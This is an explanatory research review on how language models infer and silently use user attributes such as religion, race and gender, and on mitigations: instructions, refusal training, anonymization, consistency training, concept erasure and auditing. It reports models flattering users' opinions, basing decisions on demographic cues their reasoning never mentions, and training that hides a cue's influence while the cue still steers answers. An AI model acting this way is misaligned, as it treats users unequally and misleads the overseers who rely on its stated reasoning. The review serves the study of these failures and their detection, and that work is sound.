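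The models did much better when they could see the answer of a second copy that had read the case without race or gender. They usually adopted that answer, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. But the second copy is blind to race and gender only if someone removes the words that reveal them. When GPT-4.1 wrote the blinded version itself after being told to ignore race and gender, it left in gendered pronouns in a third of its attempts. Faint cues to religion scattered through a long chat would be harder to find.

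Other studies also found instructions unreliable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, asked three models the same questions as 18 kinds of user, such as "I am Muslim" or "I am unemployed". They measured how far the score for each identity, sᵢ, lay from the average s̄:

PB = (1/18) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|

Telling models not to use the user's identity reduced this measure by 73% on a set of general-knowledge questions, but nearly all of the reduction came from one model. The same instruction increased the measure by 32% on a test of refusing harmful requests. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for Indian users, reports that asking for a "fair and unbiased" response usually reduced demographic bias but increased it in some models. In the film experiment by Yan and colleagues, a prompt to ignore demographics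 made little difference and sometimes strengthened the cue's effect. Fu and colleagues found that giving a model its own political persona changed its starting position but did little to limit how far users could move it.

### Training a model to decline to guess

Developers can also train a model to refuse when someone asks it to guess a user's religion. The training raises the probability of a refusal r after such a request q:

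L = −log P(r | user's text, q)

This loss doesn't depend on the recipe the model writes when nobody has asked about religion. So a model can minimize the loss while still encoding the user's religion and using it to choose the ingredients.

Models that avoid naming a user's group can still encode one. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) found this using stereotypical foods and hobbies, though they didn't test refusal training itself. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found more generally that linear probes can often recover what chat models refuse to state about subjects such as countries and occupations, and that the probes' readings correlate with comparisons the models make. Refusing also may not stop a model from using what it infers. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test, GPT-5 refused almost all requests for career advice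 "as a woman", but the job it chose still varied with the user's sport.

Refusals are more useful against an outsider, such as an employer who pastes an applicant's posts into a chatbot and asks for a profile. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes a way for writers to trigger refusals themselves by adding a string of text, s, to a post. A program tries random changes to the string and keeps those that increase

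J(s) = log P("I") + β log P(refusal word | "I")

so that the model begins its reply with something like "I cannot". Together with rewriting the post, this reduced the accuracy of open models' guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Removing cues could not have achieved that alone. A model that knew nothing about a writer's gender would still guess it correctly about half the time, so accuracy this low requires refusals or deliberately wrong answers. Any cue the rewriting missed remains available to a person, or to a model that the string doesn't affect.

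### Removing cues before the model reads them

Rewriting the text offers a stronger guarantee in principle, because a model can't recover a cue that is no longer there.

The anonymizer in *Stop Tracking Me!* works in a loop:

1. A model guesses an attribute from the text and explains its reasoning step by step.
2. A program picks out the words to which a model paid most attention just before guessing.
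3. Another model uses the explanation and the list of words to rewrite the revealing passages.
4. The loop starts again with the new text.

According to the study, this protects writers better than earlier anonymizers did, but rewriting can't prevent inference because a model can still guess an attribute with few possible values, such as gender. However, a guess from a text without cues reveals nothing about the writer, although a wrong guess may still harm them.

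*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) checks whether cues remain by comparing a model's guesses before and after anonymization. The model is instructed to consider style and context as well as explicit identifiers. A failed guess shows only that this model found nothing with this prompt.

Rewriting can also remove details the model needs. If the person whose cousins were staying for the fasting month used an anonymizer, it might turn the request into "What breakfast will keep people full for 15 hours?" This omits the fact that the guests can't drink during the day, so the model might suggest something salty. If the anonymizer adds "without drinking", it restores a strong cue to religion.

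Zhang and colleagues try to avoid such losses by deleting only the identity terms that don't matter to the question. This reduced the variation between identities by 77% on average. Much of that reduction follows from the design, since deleting "I am Muslim" and "I am Hindu" from otherwise identical prompts leaves nearly the same prompt. The method detects only stated identities, and the original recipe request contains none.

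### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute from a model's internal representation instead of from the text. An encoder turns a text x into activations h(x). One classifier uses them for a task, such as judging whether a tweet is positive, while a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the writer's attribute z from them. The objective is

min (encoder, task classifier) max (adversary) [L_task − λ L_adv]

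where L_task and L_adv are the errors of the task classifier and the adversary. The adversary tries to reduce its own error, and the encoder tries to increase it. The constant λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training could remove attributes such as race, gender and age from an encoder's representations of tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained the encoder against an adversary, a classifier that tried to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's output did well above chance. The result held across several tasks, attributes and datasets, and they warned against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

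A short inequality shows why an adversary's failure proves so little. If H(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the activations, then for any adversary

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − L_adv

An adversary at chance has an error of about H(z), so the right-hand side is about zero. This is true whether the encoder has removed the attribute or only hidden it from that adversary. The adversary also has to learn while the encoder keeps changing to defeat it, whereas a fresh classifier is trained on the output of a fixed encoder.

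A chatbot can't discard everything that predicts religion, because it has to understand a user who asks which prayers to say at a festival. Elazar and Goldberg's encoders didn't have this problem, because they had one narrow task that didn't require the attribute being removed.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training requires a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Researchers have mostly used it against sycophancy, with cues such as "I believe the answer is B". Such cues state the user's belief outright, so the results are only indirect evidence about beliefs the model has to infer.

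The simplest version starts with a clean prompt x and records the model's own answer y. It then adds a cue to make a second prompt x′ and trains the model to give the same answer:

L_output = −log P(y | x′)

Another version matches the activations on the two prompts, where h₀ stands for those of the original model:

L_activation = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that output training and activation training reduced sycophancy about equally. Activation training raised the share of answers in which Gemma 2 2B resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 64%. Copying in the activations from the clean prompt, which lacked the suggestion, at every layer instead raised it to 86%, so training achieved about 40% of that gain. In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the activations on clean and cued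 prompts less alike, even though the model learned to give similar answers to both.

Output training can also make a cue's influence harder to notice. The clean answer never mentions the cue, so the loss penalizes any mention of it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when a cue still changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the cue less often after output training. If the same happened with user attributes, a model might still use someone's religion but be less likely to say so.

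Imran and colleagues' alternative rewards only the behaviour that should stay constant. Suppose a model chooses option B in 5% of its answers to the clean prompt and 40% of its answers to the cued one. Each answer to the cued prompt gets the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is 0.40, p_ref is 0.05, and T is 1 if the answer is B and 0 otherwise. Choosing B earns −0.21 and choosing anything else earns +0.14, whatever the model writes in its reasoning. This reduced the influence of cue types the researchers had not trained on, and mostly preserved the model's tendency to mention them. It also works without a clean prompt, because the target can be an average over several versions. That would help with ordinary writing, where cues may run through the whole message.

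### What consistency training leaves in place

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of consistency training, always placing a suggested answer before the question. All four versions made the models follow that cue less, but the improvement was smaller for five other kinds of cue. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its influence.

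The models didn't learn when to use a cue and when to ignore it. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, suggestions of the right answer lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one. A model trained this way to ignore signs of religion might also ignore a religious fast that the user needs it to plan around.

Training also did not remove the route by which cues reached the answer. Gupta and colleagues already knew of a few attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words, that carried cues in the original models. Resetting these heads in the trained models to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

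The method also assumes that the model answers the clean prompt well. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Models may also make assumptions about the user when a prompt contains no cues. When Panda and colleagues asked models who had written such prompts, the models mostly guessed someone white, urban and well off. If those assumptions shape the clean answers, consistency training would teach models to give everyone the answers meant for that person.

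Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, applied the idea directly to politics. They trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing subjects alike, such as socialism and capitalism. Their reward for balanced framing is a product,

r = r_balance × r_helpfulness

so the model can't earn it by refusing both requests. A judge model's score for even-handed framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. But the paired prompts differ in subject, not in who is asking. A model could discuss socialism and capitalism evenly with a stranger and still favour one of them with a user who seems to support it.

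### Why training on approval can reward inference

Developers also train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which can make those answers less consistent. Christian and Mazor say sycophancy appears to be a default result of training on user preferences. The same training can reward a model for guessing the user's opinion when it is only implied.

Suppose half the raters are left-wing and half right-wing, and each group prefers an answer that leans its way 60% of the time. Without any clue to the rater's politics, a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer each win half the comparisons. Now suppose the model can infer the rater's politics correctly 80% of the time and chooses its answer accordingly. That answer wins

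0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of comparisons. Training therefore favours making the inference and acting on it, even though nobody has asked for either. More accurate guesses would increase the advantage up to 60%.

The effect of approval-based training depends on what raters reward. If they penalize partisan answers, or rate conversations that other people wrote, the advantage of using cues about the user may shrink or disappear. Eloundou and colleagues found that name-related stereotypes became less common after reinforcement learning, so training on preferences doesn't always increase differences between users. Still, a developer who combines consistency training with approval-based training may reward a model for ignoring cues in one stage and using them in the other.

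### Consistent on names but not on topics

A simple model of salary advice shows how consistency training can succeed on its own terms and leave much of the problem. Let n be 1 if the user has a Muslim-sounding name and t be 1 if they once asked about prayer times. The suggested salary is

f(n, t) = b + αn + βt

with α = −$600 and β = −$1,000. Suppose 75% of Muslim users and 5% of others have such a name, while 40% and 2% have asked about prayer times. The average gap between the groups is

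600 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.38 = $800

The developer now trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the name. The loss for a pair is

(f(1, t) − f(0, t))² = α²

The topic appears in both prompts, so its effect, β, cancels out of the loss, which then provides no gradient to change it. Once the name's effect, α, reaches zero, the model passes every test that swaps names, even on new questions, but Muslim users still get suggestions that are $380 lower on average.

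In a real network, names and topics might both affect the salary through one representation of religion. Training could then break the link between that representation and the salary, which would remove both effects. But it could also stop names from influencing the representation, which would leave the topic effect intact. Both solutions bring the loss to zero. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, results were weaker on new kinds of cue, which is a reason not to assume that a model will learn the more general solution.

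### A test of whether the training generalizes

Gupta and colleagues point out that "held-out" can mean new questions or new kinds of cue. Only new kinds of cue would expose the problem in the salary example. A developer who trained on names and stated identities should therefore test on dialect, festivals, earlier topics and real chat histories, placed in different parts of the conversation and in the chatbot's memory. For each kind of cue, let D be the average difference between answers to prompts that differ only in that cue. The share of its influence that training removes is

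R = 1 − D_after / D_before

If the training generalizes, R should be nearly as high for the new kinds of cue as for names. With real histories, which don't come in matched pairs, the developer would have to compare users from different groups who had discussed the same topics.

The test also needs a control model trained on the same answers without any cues. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, training Gemma this way produced two thirds of the improvement that output training did on the trained cue, so much of the benefit didn't come from learning to ignore cues. Identity and opinion need separate tests because Fu and colleagues found that how strongly a model reacts to one doesn't necessarily predict how strongly it reacts to the other.

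Some answers should depend on the cue, such as a meal plan for someone who is fasting. Gupta and colleagues' standard for a selective fix would suit these cases. It requires harmful influence to fall by at least 5 percentage points and useful influence to fall by no more than half as much. None of their four methods met it. Developers would also have to repeat the test after every model update, because 125 steps of ordinary fine-tuning made every model in the study, including the originals, more likely to follow the trained cue.

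## Whether editing a model's activations can remove an attribute

Consistency training made models less likely to follow a cue, but it left intact the internal pathway through which cues affected the answer. A more direct approach is to edit the activations while the model runs, removing information about religion or gender before later layers can use it. Concept erasure aims to do this by transforming activations so that a given class of probes can't predict the attribute from them. Most of its guarantees cover only linear probes, which are much simpler than the model's own layers.

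### Removing one direction after another

The simplest way to erase an attribute is to ablate a single direction in the activations, such as the one a linear probe uses to predict gender. That probe then gives every activation the same score. But a new probe trained on the edited activations can often still predict gender better than chance, because gender may correlate with many directions.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no new linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. If Pᵢ is the projection that removes the direction found in round i, the complete edit is

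P = Pₙ … P₂P₁

One test of the method used word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent one word. Before the editing, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same edited embeddings still scored 85.0%.

Dozens of rounds of projection also remove information unrelated to gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the line between the two groups' averages hid gender from linear probes about as well. It also changed the rest of the space less, so words mostly kept the same neighbours.

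### Making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe trained with a standard loss cannot learn to tell groups apart if and only if every group has the same average activation.

The first half of the proof is short. A linear probe gives activation x the score w·x + b, so a group's average score is the score of its average activation. Standard losses are convex, which means that replacing a group's varied scores with their average can never increase the loss. If z is a person's group and μ_z is that group's average activation, then

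E[loss(w·x + b, z)] ≥ E[loss(w·μ_z + b, z)]

When all the averages equal μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the score w·μ + b. So no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations.

Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

LEACE first subtracts the overall average μ from the activation. W then whitens the data, making them vary equally in every direction and removing correlations between directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction of the whitened data.

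Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the encodings of short biographies produced by BERT, a language model from 2018. The accuracy of a classifier that guessed each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men within each profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited encodings, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

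LEACE can't prevent this, because averages that are equal across a whole dataset may still differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset where gender can't be detected overall but can still be detected among nurses.

### Four points with the same average

LEACE fails completely on the earlier example, in which two numbers, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign for Republicans and different signs for Democrats. The Republicans' points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the Democrats' are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression learns weights of zero. But the product x₁x₂ is always 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, so party can be determined from it every time.

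A neural network doesn't even need to multiply. It can use two ordinary units, each of which passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The sum is 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, so a single further layer is enough to recover the attribute.

The nurses fit the same pattern. Let x₁ be 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Across everyone, x₂ alone gives no information about the group, but among nurses it identifies the group perfectly.

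Even a linear rule can still recover some information. Assigning people to the first group whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 gets three of the four points right. A probe trained with a standard loss won't find this rule, because training minimizes a convex loss rather than the number of errors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about the pair-sorting measure that many probing studies report. Suppose 90% of one group score 1 and the other 10% score −9, while everyone in the other group scores 0. Both groups average 0, but the member of the first group scores higher in 90% of pairs.

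### Matching whole distributions

An edit can prevent every possible probe from recovering the attribute only if it makes the groups' whole distributions match. In the four-point example, discarding x₂ does this, because each group then has x₁ = 1 half the time and x₁ = −1 the other half. Discarding x₂ also removes any other information it held.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for such an edit automatically. Their density-matching method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and looks for the projection that makes the groups' distributions most alike. It measures the remaining mismatch as

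MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are random members of one group, b and b′ are random members of the other, and k is a similarity score that is high for nearby points. With the paper's choice of k, the mismatch is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the attribute but also more of everything else.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, instead train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild data. An encoder e turns each activation x into a new representation z, and a decoder d rebuilds x from z and the person's attribute c. The loss is

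L = ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

HSIC measures dependence and, with a suitable similarity score, is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder already receives the attribute, so z doesn't need to contain it. The first term preserves everything else, and the second penalizes any information about the attribute in z.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, no probe of any kind can read the attribute from z, and no other representation independent of the attribute preserves more information about x. The proof assumes that an activation results from two independent factors, the attribute and everything else, and that different combinations of them always produce different activations. It describes the ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that training a real network will reach it.

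Both studies tested their methods on BERT's encodings of biographies, using nonlinear probes to look for leftover gender. Guessing would score about 53.5%.

| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

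Saillenfest and Lemberger also removed gender from word embeddings, and race from tweets encoded by DeepMoji, an older network. The "race" labels came from the dialect of the tweets. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2% on race and from 75.8% to 70.2% on sentiment. Simai and colleagues used tweets encoded by BERT, and biographies encoded by GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. With LLaMA, the autoencoder preserved about 81% accuracy on profession, but a probe could still identify gender about 63% of the time.

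All these erasure tests used one frozen vector per text, which the researchers passed to a separate classifier. A chatbot computes activations for every token at every layer and has to keep generating text from them. Its next layer can't use the autoencoder's z directly, so a developer would have to decode z first, for example by giving the decoder the same attribute for every user. Simai and colleagues did use their decoder to make text from Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, but toxicity is a property of the text, not something the model inferred about a user.

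### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The strongest practical evidence for editing comes from a much simpler method. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical résumés.

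Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple setting, the warnings seemed to work, and bias was close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same warnings, racial bias rose from 2% to 11% in Mistral Small 24B and reached 6% to 9% in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

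Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's page, an obvious possible cause, made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the bias, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

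For open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. At each layer, they calculated the average activation for each group in a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. The difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies, gave a direction u of length 1. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

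They made this edit for race and gender, at every token and every layer. Suppose one group averages 8 along a direction and the other averages 12. Ordinary ablation would set everyone to 0, a value the later layers may rarely receive, whereas this edit sets everyone to 10. In early tests, ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

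After the edit, bias was below 2.5% in all four open models and every setting tested, and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for Mistral and Gemma-2, by 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models were already unbiased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

In one test that came close to silent inference, the researchers anonymized the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory suggested a white one. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this gap even though the directions it used came from different data. The success of an edit aimed at race is good evidence that race was part of the reason for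 the gap, though college names may also signal prestige or region.

These results show that an edit can make hiring decisions fairer on average, but not that it removes the attribute, and Karvonen and Marks don't claim that it does. Individual decisions can also change even when the average gap is small, as they did when Christian and Mazor told models to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders. Religion has many groups, so it probably needs more than one direction.

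### What debiased word embeddings still reveal

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that a successful edit removes the information. It examines two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One deleted the component of each gender-neutral word's embedding that lay along the direction from "she" to "he". The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop. Both methods worked well by the usual measure of bias, a word's position along the gender direction.

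But the words still formed mostly the same groups. After the first method, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". An algorithm that saw no labels sorted the 1,000 most gender-associated words into two clusters. These clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time after the first method, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. After the second method, they matched 85.6% of the time.

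Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original association for 88.9% of the words after the first method and 96.5% after the second. Deleting one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged, so a word's neighbours still reveal its associations.

Gonen and Goldberg's finding is compatible with the hiring results because the two studies tested different things. Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier that could learn from any remaining trace of gender. Karvonen and Marks kept the language model fixed, so its later layers, which had learned to use the original activations, couldn't adapt to the traces left after the edit. Adaptation also mattered in Belrose and colleagues' profession classifier, where much of the gender gap returned once they refitted it. An edit is therefore likely to protect a finished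 model better than one that developers keep training. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether further training would lead a model to get around erasure by storing the attribute nonlinearly.

### How later layers can rebuild an attribute

A model can rebuild an erased attribute even when its weights stay fixed, because the words that revealed the attribute are still in the conversation. At each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose an edit sets the final token's reading for "Muslim user" to 0 at layer 20, while the earlier word "fasting" still has a reading of 6. If layer 21 puts a tenth of the final token's attention on "fasting" and copies the reading unchanged, the final token's reading rises to 0.6.

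Editing every token at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, blocks this route for the direction they chose. But each edit also changes what later layers compute, so a direction measured in the unedited model may no longer be the right one. Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting LEACE separately to each layer and then applying all the edits at once may not fully erase a concept. Their solution, concept scrubbing, works through the layers in order:

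1. Fit LEACE to the activations entering the first layer.
2. Apply the edit and run that layer.
3. Fit LEACE to the activations that result.
4. Continue to the last layer.

This removes everything a standard linear probe could learn about the attribute at each point the researchers edit, at least in the data used for fitting. It doesn't control what happens inside a layer between two edits. In the four-point example, the layer could compute the attribute from x₁ and x₂, then use it to lower a salary suggestion. The next edit would remove any linear trace of the attribute, but the suggested salary would still be lower.

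Some indirect evidence suggests that later layers can rebuild erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing them in any of the first seven layers barely affected BERT's ability to fill in missing words, and the largest effect came at layer 11. They suggest that BERT mainly uses parts of speech at layer 11. But the same pattern would appear if later layers restored the information after an early edit and too few layers remained to restore it after a late one.

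Studies haven't settled whether editing a model's activations can remove a user attribute. Tam ablated a model's partisan direction, but the model still gave a conservative answer about Medicare. Yan and colleagues weakened the effects of some cues but did not check whether a probe could still detect the attribute.

### What erasing religion might cost

When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. The same edit made Pythia 6.9B worse at predicting text than a program that used only word frequencies. Nearly every sentence depends on parts of speech, so removing information about religion would probably do less damage overall. But the damage would mostly affect questions about religion, so a broad test such as MMLU might barely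 show it.

The problem is that a user's religion is correlated with what the user asks about. Suppose 40% of Muslim users and 2% of other users ask about prayer times. Let u be the change in the activation when the model represents the user as Muslim, and t the change when the subject is prayer times. If the model identifies every user correctly, the difference between the two groups' average activations is

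u + (0.40 − 0.02)t = u + 0.38t

An edit that removes this difference also removes part of the topic. If u (the user's religion) and t (the topic) are perpendicular and equally long, simple projection removes about 13% of t whenever someone asks about prayer times, even if that person is a history student who isn't Muslim. If the model doesn't represent users' religion at all, u is zero and the edit removes the topic completely. An auditor might see the gap between groups disappear and wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using religion, when the edit had removed the information about what the question was about.

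More sophisticated erasure doesn't avoid this conflict. Simai and colleagues' proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, but religion is not independent of the information needed to answer questions about prayer. They tested what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial data with three useful quantities, one of which was correlated with the attribute. Their method always kept the attribute hidden and preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly, but it preserved less of the third as the correlation grew stronger. Some of the lost information may be needed to give a suitable answer. Yan and colleagues warn that removing a direction for age could stop a model from adapting its recommendations to a child.

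Erasure also may not give the answer the model would have given without the cue. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERTy*, using medical posts written by GPT-4o. They generated matching versions of each post that differed in a symptom and measured how much the change affected a model's diagnosis. They then used LEACE to erase the symptom from the model's activations and checked whether the diagnosis changed by the same amount. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, LEACE had an average error of 0.65. Comparing the post with a similar one that differed in that symptom gave an average error of 0.36.

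A developer could reduce the damage by comparing Muslim and non-Muslim users who ask about the same thing. The topic would then cancel out of the difference, leaving only u. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar by training each probe on people from a single profession, which also makes gender harder to recover among nurses. For religion, the developer would need enough non-Muslims asking about prayer times to compute a reliable average. The model could still infer the user's religion again from the words of the question.

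## What it would take to verify that an attribute is not used

A developer might train or edit a model and then claim that it ignores religion when it suggests salaries. No number of tests in which the salary stays the same can prove this, because the next chat could contain a cue that nobody tested. An auditor can still narrow down how often, and in what kinds of chat, the model might be using religion, and some kinds of evidence narrow this down much further than others.

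### The model's own account

The easiest evidence to obtain is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but researchers have long doubted that it is complete. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes causal experiments from 2023 by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, who argued that written reasoning often fails to reflect what produced the answer.

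*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. The search covered seven models that decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or weakens it. A factor counts as an unstated bias if changing it flips significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, and if the deciding model cites it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

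Religion met both conditions for Claude Sonnet 4. Over 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. The model treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version, and in the other it judged that good credit outweighed the same debt.

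These applications stated the religion outright. Models probably mention an inferred religion even less often, since *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found that models mentioned subtle biases in their reasoning much less often than explicit ones.

Checking a model's reasoning for prejudiced remarks is not enough to verify that it didn't use an attribute. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used classifiers to label 27,308 chains of thought from five models and found that the reasoning was about equally coherent whatever type of answer followed. Openly biased statements about gender were only one of several behaviours associated with biased answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning with bias in the output for five models and 11 kinds of bias. In most cases the correlation was below 0.6,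 so each accounts for less than 36% of the variation in the other.

Mentioning an attribute doesn't prove that a model used it, either. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the loan task, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as citing the factor, so their search drops the factor. The other six models cited religion too often in the loan task for it to qualify as an unstated bias, but this doesn't show that religion had no effect on their decisions. The search finds hidden influences, but a developer can't treat an empty result as proof that there are none.

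Written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

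Silence about religion therefore rules out very little. An auditor can still use the reasoning for leads, because a mention suggests something to test.

### What a thousand unchanged pairs prove

Counterfactual tests give a limit in numbers. Suppose an auditor runs n pairs of chats that differ only in cues to religion, and the answer never changes. If it would change in a fraction p of all such pairs, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

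(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 pairs, the limit is about 0.3%. A service that handles a million similar chats a day could stay within that limit and still change 3,000 answers a day because of religion. Testing 30,000 pairs would lower the limit to 0.01%, or 100 answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but auditors often fill a few templates with many names, and pairs from the same template may behave alike. If 1,000 pairs come from 50 templates, the effective sample is closer to 50, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 5.8%.

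It also assumes that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time whoever is asking, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so 1,000 pairs would contain about 180 changed answers that have nothing to do with religion. The auditor could compare the number of changed answers with the number from 1,000 pairs of identical prompts, but chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 3.4 points between the two sets, more than ten times the 0.3% limit. Auditors can avoid the problem by switching the randomness off or reading the probability of each answer directly.

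To verify that a model doesn't use an attribute, the auditor also has to count every flip beyond those that randomness explains, whichever direction it goes. Arcuschin and colleagues test whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, which suits a search for discrimination against a group. But if, in 1,000 decisions, religion turned 50 approvals into rejections and 50 rejections into approvals, their test would find nothing, although the model had used religion in 100 of them.

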